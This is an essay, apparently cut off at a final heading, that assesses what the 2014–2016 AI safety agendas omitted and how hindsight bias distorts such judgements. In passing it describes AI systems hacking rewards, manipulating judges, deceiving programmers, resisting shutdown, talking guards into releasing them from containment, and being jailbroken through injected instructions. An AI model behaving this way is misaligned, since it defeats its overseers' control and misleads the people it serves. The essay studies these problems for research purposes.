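# Judging what the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 left out, without hindsight bias

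## What the agendas of 2014–2016 listed and left out

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. Between the end of 2014 and the middle of 2016, several groups published research agendas for the field, listing problems they wanted other people to work on. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. A third came out of a conference on the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter. Machine learning researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley wrote the fourth.

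Writers soon treated the four as a set. Mallah (2017), a survey of the field compiled for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that supports work on the risks of powerful technologies, notes that it borrowed heavily from all of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper on teaching AI systems from human feedback, also lists all four among the works it builds on. Ten years on, several problems that take up much of researchers' time are absent from these documents or appear only in a footnote. Here, an omission is a problem that researchers now widely think is important but that an agenda did not set as a research problem.

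### AI then and since

In 2014 much of the excitement in AI surrounded deep reinforcement learning (deep RL). In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The learning is "deep" when the actions are chosen by a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as the picture on a screen, into an output, such as a joystick move. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used deep RL to train networks of a single design to play dozens of Atari video games, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Deep RL is prone to what researchers call reward hacking. A person has to specify the reward, and the agent will take whatever route earns the most, even one that defeats the reward's purpose.

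From about 2018 the field's focus moved to language models. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then adapt it to particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could translate, summarise and write simple programs after reading a few examples or a written request. To turn such models into usable assistants, companies added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes the same two-part design, a learned reward and an agent that trains on it. The best-known product built with RLHF was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

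Reinforcement learning became prominent again in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a language model trained with it to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a similar model, which used rewards for mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. By 2026 companies were using such training to build agents that run programs, browse the web and work on one task for hours. The kind of AI that the 2014–2016 agendas addressed thus became less prominent soon after they were published, then returned in a form built on language models.

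### The four documents

The earliest agenda is also the most abstract. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, addressed computer scientists and mathematicians who were willing to think about machines far more capable than people. The report first bore the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and Soares (2015), in *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, summarised it under that name for FLI's readers. It has six topics, and four of them concern reliable reasoning:

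- Realistic world-models. Ray Solomonoff's classic theory of learning places the learner outside the world and feeds it one bit at a time. What is the right theory for an agent that is itself a part of the world it studies?
- Decision theory. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself will do whatever the copy does. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and so recommends that both betray each other, which leaves both worse off. What would a better rule look like?
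- Logical uncertainty. Someone can have the full plans of a complicated machine and still not know from which chute the ball will drop, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory has no place for this sort of ignorance.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself? It cannot work out the successor's moves in advance, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious way of proving the successor's reasoning sound.

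The fifth topic is tolerance of human error, or "corrigibility". The toy problem here is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses a shutdown button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. The sixth is value learning. A system that learns from examples of happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad" may conclude that people value human-shaped things that act happy, and build puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold for almost any sufficiently advanced system, so they wrote little about the methods of 2014. Soares compared such work to the toy models Butler Lampson used to study covert channels, a computer security problem, two decades before anyone encountered one in practice.

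*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is by far the broadest of the four and is addressed to AI researchers at large. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the article, which appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, with help from people at that year's conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter based on it. The short-term half covers jobs and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then four headings for computer scientists: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against outsiders, and control after the system is running. Its example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its bin on the floor and starts again. The long-term half applies the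 same four headings to systems that match or surpass people at most mental tasks, and covers the problems of the MIRI agenda in a paragraph or two each.

FLI also circulated a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to potential grant applicants. Unlike the article, it includes questions about forecasting AI progress and a long chapter on containment, or ways to run a dangerous system without letting it affect the outside world. One suggested project is to repeat the "AI box experiment", in which a person plays an AI and tries to talk a human guard into letting it out.

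*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) differs in style from the earlier agendas. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote it for working machine learning researchers and wanted problems on which experiments could begin at once. Their subject is accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrate all five of their problems with an office-cleaning robot.

1. Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way through the room.
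2. Reward hacking. If the reward is for seeing no mess, the robot can shut its eyes.
3. Scalable oversight. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owners have no time to check every decision.
4. Safe exploration. It may try out new ways to mop, though not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
5. Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that served it well in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

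For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" goes through possible remedies and explains where they fail. To limit a robot's side effects, for example, a designer could subtract from its reward a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. But then the robot would resist every change, including those that people make. It would be better to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that simply stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. For oversight, the paper proposes an experiment in which an agent learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward in only a random tenth of the episodes, with Atari games as the next step.

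The paper discusses reinforcement learning throughout. Amodei and colleagues give three trends as reasons for studying safety problems, the first of which is the growing promise of reinforcement learning, and they add that some of their problems make sense only in that setting. Another trend is toward autonomy. They write that systems that only give people recommendations can usually do limited harm, whereas a system that controls machinery can do harm that nobody can correct. The paper does mention a language model in an example of distributional shift, where the model might produce offensive text while being confident that the text is fine.

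MIRI's second agenda followed a month later. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) survey eight research areas and ask how to keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests as the systems grow more capable. MIRI's announcement of 27 July, *New paper* (2016), relates the eight areas to both MIRI's older agenda and *Concrete Problems*. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, explained the agenda to a general audience in a talk, which MIRI published in written form as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future systems would probably still rely on something like deep learning, and asked what goes wrong when such systems simply get better at scoring points.

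One of the eight research areas is informed oversight, in which a system produces a report along with its work to help an overseer judge it. For example, a capable AI rewarded for writing good stories might plagiarise, which is easier to do than to detect, or manipulate the person judging them into giving a bad story a high mark. Three other areas address a different problem. If a robot's plan for making a sandwich works 99.9 per cent of the time, and stopping people from switching it off would raise that to 99.9999 per cent, the robot has a reason to stop them. The three areas are measures of impact, "mild optimization" (a system stops looking for better plans once it has a good enough one) and the removal of incentives to gather power or resources. The remaining four are robust imitation of humans, goals about the real world that a system cannot meet by seizing its reward button, "conservative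 concepts" that exclude odd borderline cases such as a toxic sandwich, and the detection of ambiguity.

Taylor went into the mathematics of ambiguity. In "Knows What It Knows" learning, a program receives examples one at a time and must either answer or declare the example ambiguous and see its label. It fails if any answer is off by more than a small margin ε. The program keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far and requests a label whenever their predictions differ by more than ε. With a small finite set of hypotheses, or a simple linear family, it can succeed with high probability and few requests. MIRI concedes in its write-up that the guarantee depends on the true hypothesis being among those considered, which it will not be for the real world.

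### What is missing

A researcher of 2026 who reads these documents will notice that seven familiar problems are absent or barely there:

- Misuse: people may set out to do harm with an AI system, for example to break into computers or to make a weapon.
- Measurement of dangerous capabilities: developers need tests that show whether a model could give serious help with such harm, or evade human control.
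- Deceptive behaviour as a research task: someone has to produce deception in actual models, detect it and try to remove it.
- Attacks through natural-language instructions: a user can talk a model out of its rules, or hide commands in a web page that the model will read and obey.
- Removable safety training: a person who has a copy of a model's network can often undo its refusals with a little further training.
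- Flattery of users: models that learn from human approval tend to agree with people and to praise their work.
- The moral status of AI: some AI systems might have interests of their own that people ought to respect.

The agendas differ too much for a single verdict on what they missed, and misuse is the plainest case. Amodei and colleagues list it, under the word "abuse", among related subjects. A footnote gives the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website, but they don't discuss misuse further. Russell and colleagues pose it as a question, at least for weapons, asking whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. They also think AI techniques will probably be used in cyber-attacks. Soares and Fallenstein only touch on misuse, in a remark about the moral hazard of a few operators having total control over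 a superintelligent system.

The MIRI agenda of 2014 discusses deception almost throughout, but as something to prevent by design. Soares and Fallenstein want a system whose way of reasoning gives it no incentive to deceive its programmers, rather than one that tries to deceive them and fails. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* covers detection in a subsection called "Detecting intent to deceive". It describes a system that behaves well inside its container to win trust, and calls for research on reading an AI's beliefs and goals from the outside, to catch the moment when it first thinks of deceiving anyone. *Concrete Problems* has no such subsection. It mentions a robot that hides from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes, and warns that a capable agent might recognize a trap and avoid it. The complaint that the agendas left out detecting deception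 is therefore right about *Concrete Problems* but wrong about the survey, although the survey does not propose an experiment in which somebody makes a model deceive and then tries to catch it.

The survey is also the exception on dangerous capabilities and moral status. It lists the abilities that a system would probably need in order to be dangerous (improving itself, planning strategically, manipulating people) and suggests an alarm triggered by some measure of general ability. The alarm would guard against a break-out, which makes it quite different from a test that a company runs before releasing a product, but it does involve monitoring a level of capability. On moral status, the survey raises the concern that testing an AI's ethics in simulated worlds could harm the simulated beings, if they matter morally. Soares and Fallenstein address the subject in one footnote, where they say that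 benefits to humans should not come at the expense of sentient animals or machines. Amodei and colleagues do not raise it.

The traces of the remaining three are fainter. The closest the agendas come to flattery is Taylor's story-writer, which manipulates its judge, and Soares and Fallenstein's remark that punishing an agent for grabbing control would teach it to "deceive and mollify the programmers". The mechanism is recognisable, but the agendas don't mention its everyday form, a chatbot that tells a student that a weak essay is brilliant. Attacks on AI systems appear as altered images, such as the picture of a panda in MIRI's write-up that a classifier takes for a gibbon after a tiny change. The survey does discuss persuasion through language, but there the machine persuades the human. The closest topic to outsiders removing an AI's safety training is the survey's question of whether an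 AI will keep its goals while it improves itself, but in that case the AI makes the changes.

Most of these brief mentions don't make up for the omission, because a footnote doesn't get anyone to work on a problem. They do show that some of the missing ideas had already occurred to people who were writing agendas, and that others had hardly been mentioned. Which omissions could those people have avoided at the time, and how could anyone tell today?

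## How hindsight distorts judgements of what was foreseeable

Anyone answering those questions today knows how AI developed after 2016. They know, for instance, that chatbots came to flatter their users and that people learned to persuade language models to break their rules. This knowledge can distort their answers in at least three ways.

People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Someone with this bias who reads *Concrete Problems* concludes that the faults of chatbots must have been foreseeable when it was written.

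Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can occur even when nobody disputes the odds. Suppose a team in 2016 soundly estimated that a problem had a 5 per cent chance of ever mattering, and therefore wrote about likelier problems instead. If the problem later turns out to matter, a critic who accepts that estimate but still calls the team careless is showing outcome bias.

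The third distortion is sorting past work into present-day categories. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who studied the past with one eye on the present and divided its people into those who had helped to bring the present about and those who had stood in the way. A reader can do the same to a research agenda by scoring it on how closely it resembles a list of the problems of 2026. The reader then treats Taylor's story-writing AI, which manipulates its judge, as a clumsy early paper on flattery, and overlooks decision theory, although MIRI's researchers thought it one of their main subjects. Correcting estimates of how likely events seemed at the time doesn't remove this distortion. The reader also has to ask how the researchers understood their own problems.

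### The experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave students a 150-word account of an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account listed points on both sides. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and knew the mountains, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. The students then divided 100 per cent probability among four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence saying that a different one of the endings had really happened, so three of those four groups were misinformed.

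| Ending | Average probability from students told no ending | Average probability from students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which used this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The effect was stronger for the endings that had seemed least likely, which makes it harder to judge how surprising the rise of chatbots was.

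Fischhoff also asked students to rate how relevant each sentence of the account was to the result, on a seven-point scale. In one class, students who knew no ending rated the sentence about the officers' caution 4.28. Those told of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory 4.11. So knowing the ending changes which parts of a document stand out. The footnote on "abuse" in *Concrete Problems* stands out to a reader in 2026, but a reader in 2016 had little reason to give it more attention than the sentences around it.

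Some of the shift could be honest learning, since people can learn something about two armies from the result of a war. To test this, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending in a second experiment and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points on average over the estimates of people who really had not known it, and the difference from the original 10.8 was within chance. (The effect was weaker this time for the Gurkha war itself, which Fischhoff put down to sampling error.) In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered, which is the same task as judging an author of 2016. The reported ending still gained 8.7 points.

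Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A researcher who says in 2026 that he was worried about chatbots in 2016 may be sincere, but a document dated 2016 would be better evidence.

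*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) studied judgements of blame rather than probability. Its 76 participants, all Stanford students, heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. No ships used the river in winter, but ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator raised it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's rule that a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. With these figures, an operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

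One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting before any flood, and six of its 25 members, or 24 per cent, wanted the city to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In that group, 15 of 26, or 57.7 per cent, said the city should have hired one. Most of these mock jurors thus found negligence in a choice that three quarters of the planners had made. The students did not deliberate together as a jury would, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that a trial may invite blame in a way that a meeting does not. But both groups were told to decide by the 10 per cent rule.

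Testing for outcome bias requires a different experiment, which tells people the odds so that they can't misjudge them. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a man of 55 with heart pain whose doctor chose an operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the version with the good outcome higher 44 per cent of the time and the version with the bad outcome higher 9 per cent of the time. Participants whom Baron and Hershey asked in the same series of studies said that outcomes should not count. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer,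 Kam and colleagues, 2023) reported a preregistered replication with 692, which again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, described in the paper as small. That converts to a *d* of about 0.35, close to the later estimate. The 1991 paper also estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions and, at most, the decisions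 of somewhere between 7 and 27 per cent of people. Both analyses found that almanac-style trivia questions produce unusually large effects, which suggests that the average overstates the bias for real events.

Replication results are also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of repeated studies, lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's paper. The successful one, with 890 participants, found a *d* of 0.60 in the experiment where people try to ignore what they know. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, and a *d* of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies also looked at symptoms of depression and report the null result in nearly the same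 words. I would not rely heavily on any single experiment here, including the original, but the pooled evidence supports a moderate bias that a careful judge should expect to have.

Expecting hindsight bias does not prevent it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's third group, the judge reminded participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events might have gone differently. Fourteen of the 25 (56 per cent) found against the city, almost the same share as without the reminder. Their review of earlier work lists other failed remedies, including telling people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. This matters for AI safety because many people in the field know the literature. *Hindsight bias*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many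 of them write, retells the Gurkha experiment.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff's explanation is that people fit the news of an outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, without noticing. After a warning, they may accept that their estimate is too high, but they still don't know by how much, and the warning doesn't help them recall the reasons they once had for expecting something else.

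A more promising method is to make people produce those reasons themselves. In experiments published in 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific studies to people and told some of them the results. Those who knew a result found it more predictable. According to FORRT, a later team reproduced this effect with 608 participants (*d* = 0.40). The bias shrank but did not vanish when Slovic and Fischhoff had people explain how the study could have come out the other way. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the judge's instruction in their own experiment failed because it only invited jurors to imagine alternatives, whereas the successful studies made people state their reasons. Still, Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias, so expectations should be modest. To apply the method to the agendas of 2014–2016, one could write a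 believable history in which language models remained a minor tool, then see which omissions still look like mistakes.

Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from whoever is judging. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that one jury rules on negligence without hearing about the harm. Nobody can do this for the AI safety agendas, because everyone competent to judge them knows about ChatGPT.

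### Two institutional answers

Patent offices and courts routinely decide what was foreseeable. An inventor cannot patent something obvious, but nearly every invention looks obvious once somebody has explained it. American examiners and judges must therefore decide whether the invention would have been obvious, at a fixed date in the past, to a person of ordinary skill in that field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) the Supreme Court broke this into steps. A court establishes what the "prior art" (earlier patents, publications and products) contained, then how the invention differs from it, and then how much skill an ordinary worker in the field had. It may also consider circumstantial evidence, such as whether people had long wanted a solution and whether others had tried and failed.

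The imaginary skilled worker is better read than any real one, since the law presumes that he knows all the relevant prior art. He is less inventive than the best real workers, and the issue in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) was how much less. The case concerned a car's accelerator pedal that combined two known devices, an adjustable pedal and an electronic sensor. The lower court had looked for something in the prior art that specifically pointed to the combination, partly to guard against hindsight. The Supreme Court acknowledged that danger but found the test too rigid, holding that a skilled person has ordinary creativity and can fit known pieces together without written instructions. Likewise, even if nobody in AI safety had written down a problem in its modern form by 2016, it may still have been a short step from two things that everybody in the field knew.

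Patent law has not eliminated hindsight bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* lists patent evaluation among the practical fields where other disciplines have found it. In experiments by the law professor Gregory Mandel, mock jurors who had seen an invention were much more likely to call it obvious than people who had seen only the problem it solved. Telling jurors to avoid hindsight did not fix this. The procedure does at least make jurors argue about documents and dates, which other people can check.

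Patent law also doesn't address how to choose among problems. An inventor needs one idea, while someone writing an agenda has to choose a few problems out of many. A problem might have been quite obvious in 2016 and still have looked no more urgent than fifty others. Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is about this difficulty. Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, American codebreakers had read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor the warships were. The meaning seemed plain after the attack, but Tokyo had also been asking for reports on ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to South-East Asia. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as possible targets.

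Wohlstetter called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise". In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure beforehand, with conflicting meanings. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff names her book as a strong influence on his experiments and recalls how it traced the blame that fell on Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, for missing signals buried in noise. She asks whether the signal an accused commander missed stood out from the false alarms around it. To answer that, an investigator also has to read the records of the false alarms, which nobody has a reason to keep.

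### Excusing everything

Correcting for hindsight bias can go too far. A lenient judge who knows that hindsight makes every failure look foreseeable may decide that none was, and so excuse careless authors as well as unlucky ones.

The experiments don't support such leniency. Kamin and Rachlinski showed that people judging before and after a flood disagree, but not that those judging before it are right. They mention a possible "foresight bias" that leads people to underrate whatever has not happened yet. In their story, the city's own Disaster Preparedness Commission had described in a memorandum how ice could dam the river under the bridge, and had recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The city's decision may still have been reasonable, as most of the planners thought, but the flood was not unimaginable.

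Outcomes can also be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, the outcome adds nothing to an assessment of the decision. Usually the judge doesn't, so a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, just as the loss of a space shuttle is a reason to open an inquiry. A run of results is stronger evidence, because it shows whether someone's estimates were any good. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for handling such information haphazardly instead of systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about the original decision. On this view, the seven problems missing from the agendas justify an investigation, and whether they also justify criticism depends on the findings.

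### Judging an agenda

A fair judge of a research agenda would first set a cutoff date for what its writers could have known. The obvious choice is the day of publication, which differs for each document. Using the end of 2016 for all of them is simpler, but it assumes Soares and Fallenstein knew of two years of other people's work that they could not have read.

The judge then needs a record of what was public by that date. Published papers are the main source, but talks, blog posts and conference programmes also count if somebody can date them. The Nixon study shows why recollections are weak evidence. Without private drafts and emails, a judge cannot always tell whether a problem never occurred to anyone or was considered and dropped.

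The next step is to choose a standard of competence, because what counts as foreseeable depends heavily on whose knowledge we assume. A capable machine learning researcher in 2016 knew that altered images could fool a classifier, while a computer security specialist would have routinely thought about criminals. Patent law's hypothetical worker, who has read everything in the field, seems too strict a standard for a paper that a few people wrote alongside other work. But an agenda claims to tell a field what to study, so its authors can reasonably be expected to look beyond their own specialty, at least by asking a colleague in a neighboring one.

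The last requirement is a count of the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a search of the literature before 2017 finds five papers on a problem that later became important. If the same search finds about five papers on each of forty other problems that never amounted to much, those five papers gave an author no reason to choose this problem over the rest. The value of a warning depends on how often that much warning appears for problems that turn out to be serious, divided by how often it appears for problems that do not. If this ratio is close to one, the warning was almost no evidence at the time that the problem would become serious. The count is hard to make fairly, because a search that uses the vocabulary of 2026 will mostly find the warnings that came true.

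## Three explanations for the missing problems

After collecting the documents and counting the false alarms, a judge still has to explain the omissions, which may not have been mistakes. They may have been foreseeable, meaning that a careful author could have avoided them with what was public at the time, but habits of the field got in the way. They may have been paradigm-bound, meaning that the AI methods then dominant made the problems hard to state, or even to see. Or the authors may have known about the problems and left them out on purpose. Such an omission is a declared exclusion if the author names the problem and says that the document won't deal with it.

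Researchers have argued for versions of all three explanations, but mostly without these seven problems in mind, so applying their arguments here takes care.

### Habits of the field

The bluntest criticism comes from Ngo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he describes two communities with different "ontologies", the basic concepts people use to think about a subject. Machine learning (ML) researchers of the 2010s pictured an agent whose designer writes its reward function. People working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue what their makers intend, had other concepts, such as situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and that its makers may be training or testing it. Another was telling an AI in plain language what to do. Ngo recalls that even this struck ML researchers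 as a kind of "type error", because in their picture goals came from the reward function.

If he is right, that would help explain why some of the seven problems were left out. If a system doesn't take instructions, nobody will ask how a stranger might talk it out of following them. A model that behaves well only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested, which is hard to discuss without a concept like situational awareness.

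In Ngo's account, alignment researchers had the better concepts and then spent years translating them for ML researchers who did not want them. The ML researchers' objections seemed nitpicky, partly because the two sides talked past each other and partly, he thinks, because the ML researchers were looking for reasons to say no. Those who did accept an idea rarely followed it through, since that might have meant changing careers. He also thinks the translators sometimes confused themselves. His example is "goal misgeneralization", the ML-friendly name for what happens when a system learns the wrong goal in training and then pursues it competently elsewhere. The name implies that the system missed a correct way to generalise, but Ngo thinks "correct generalization" has no clear definition. He now values his own paper on alignment from a deep learning perspective much less than he did, and he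 thinks the funder Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, made a significant mistake by pushing for engagement with ML concepts.

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes *Concrete Problems* as an early step in a partial shift towards pragmatic, experimental work around the time of OpenAI's founding. The post is mainly about how work done in the name of alignment sped up AI development at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo traces the earlier shift mainly through the public writings of Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Christiano argued that AI as capable as people might be "prosaic", meaning that existing methods could produce it without new discoveries about intelligence. Ngo thinks that events have vindicated this argument but that Christiano drew the wrong lesson from it. In Ngo's view, Christiano treated work on prosaic AI as an alternative to understanding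 intelligence, although researchers might have used that understanding to align a system that somebody else had built without it. Ngo also writes that researchers' habitual reluctance to criticise powerful people and companies led them to accept almost any argument that building AI systems or allying with AI companies would serve safety.

The agendas allow a rough test of Ngo's view. If deference to ML made the field lose its better ideas, the least deferential agenda should have the fewest gaps. That would be MIRI's 2014 agenda, which had little to do with the methods of the time. Its independence from ML seems to have helped with only one of the seven problems. Soares and Fallenstein discuss deception far more than *Concrete Problems* does, as Ngo would expect, but their agenda omits or barely mentions the other six.

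Ngo's own footnote supports the same conclusion. He writes that training models to follow instructions helped make "giving an AI an instruction" respectable, but partly through the persona, a character that the model plays. He adds that this concept fits neither community's ontology. So the alignment researchers were missing something too. Judging the concepts of the 2010s by how well they describe language models also invites hindsight bias.

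Readers who replied to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* were divided. One agreed with it about an OpenAI project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This reader wrote that the project was a deliberate attempt to put alignment into ML terms so that ML researchers could contribute, and that its disappointing results were somewhat predictable, though the reader had not been very confident of that beforehand. Another thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until there is a scientific understanding of honesty. Under a companion post, an early contributor to MIRI's kind of mathematics called it extremely enjoyable but doubted that it had much to do with aligning the AIs that companies are building now. If that doubt is right, an agenda written wholly in the older concepts would also have had gaps.

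Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute, criticized a different habit in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They took three of the five problems from the 2016 paper, matched each to real failures, and asked whether the category explained what had gone wrong. All their cases began before 2020, so none involves a chatbot.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to identify a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and killed her. The person hired to watch the road was looking at a phone. Uber had a way for managers to review what its operators did, but they rarely used it, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes in the United States, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". An engineer might instead treat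 the crash as a problem of absent supervision and design a car that copes without its supervisor. In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and it neither braked nor sounded a warning. The override worked, and the driver could have taken over at any moment, but he had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to do so.

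*Concrete Problems* requires an accident to be unexpected, but Raji and Dobbe point out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where anyone should have expected failures.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records. In the 2016 paper, a side effect is something like a robot knocking over a vase, whereas the harm at Netflix came from a company's choice that benefited itself and harmed others. Subscribers could sue because American law gives video records unusual protection, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would otherwise have backed down. They contrast this with screen addiction, where the law offers less help and companies have changed little. They also include harms that occur before a system acts, such as the collection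 of millions of faces to train facial recognition and the poorly paid work of labelling disturbing images.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is the IBM Watson system, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles, which were a poor substitute. When regulators approved a new kind of cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The 2016 category fits this example best, since good feedback really was hard to get. Raji and Dobbe also conclude that some jobs are unsuited to machine learning, a lesson the category doesn't include. IBM's tool for genetic data did better because such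 data are consistent and well structured.

The general lesson was available by June 2016, in fields that ML researchers did not usually read. Subscribers had sued Netflix in 2009, and psychologists had published on people's over-reliance on automation by 1997. The Tesla crash happened a few weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out, but the NTSB did not publish its findings until 2017, and the Uber crash happened in 2018.

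One can reply to Raji and Dobbe that *Concrete Problems* was never meant to explain why companies neglect safety, and that Russell and colleagues had put privacy, liability and jobs on their list the year before. But Raji and Dobbe's complaints barely overlap with the seven missing problems. They come close to misuse when they reject the assumption that designers mean well, but safety culture, over-reliance and the treatment of data workers are not on the list. This is a reason for caution about the list of seven, which reflects what safety researchers happen to worry about in 2026.

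Both papers attribute the missing problems to habits, but nearly opposite ones. Ngo thinks that safety researchers listened too much to the ML mainstream, while Raji and Dobbe think that they paid too little attention to the society around the machine. The two views overlap somewhat, because Ngo also wants more attention to power and praises work on the politics of the AI safety community. But Ngo would have advised an author in 2016 to keep new ideas away from unsympathetic outsiders until the ideas were stronger, while Raji and Dobbe would have advised bringing in accident investigators, patients and pedestrians.

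### The methods of the time

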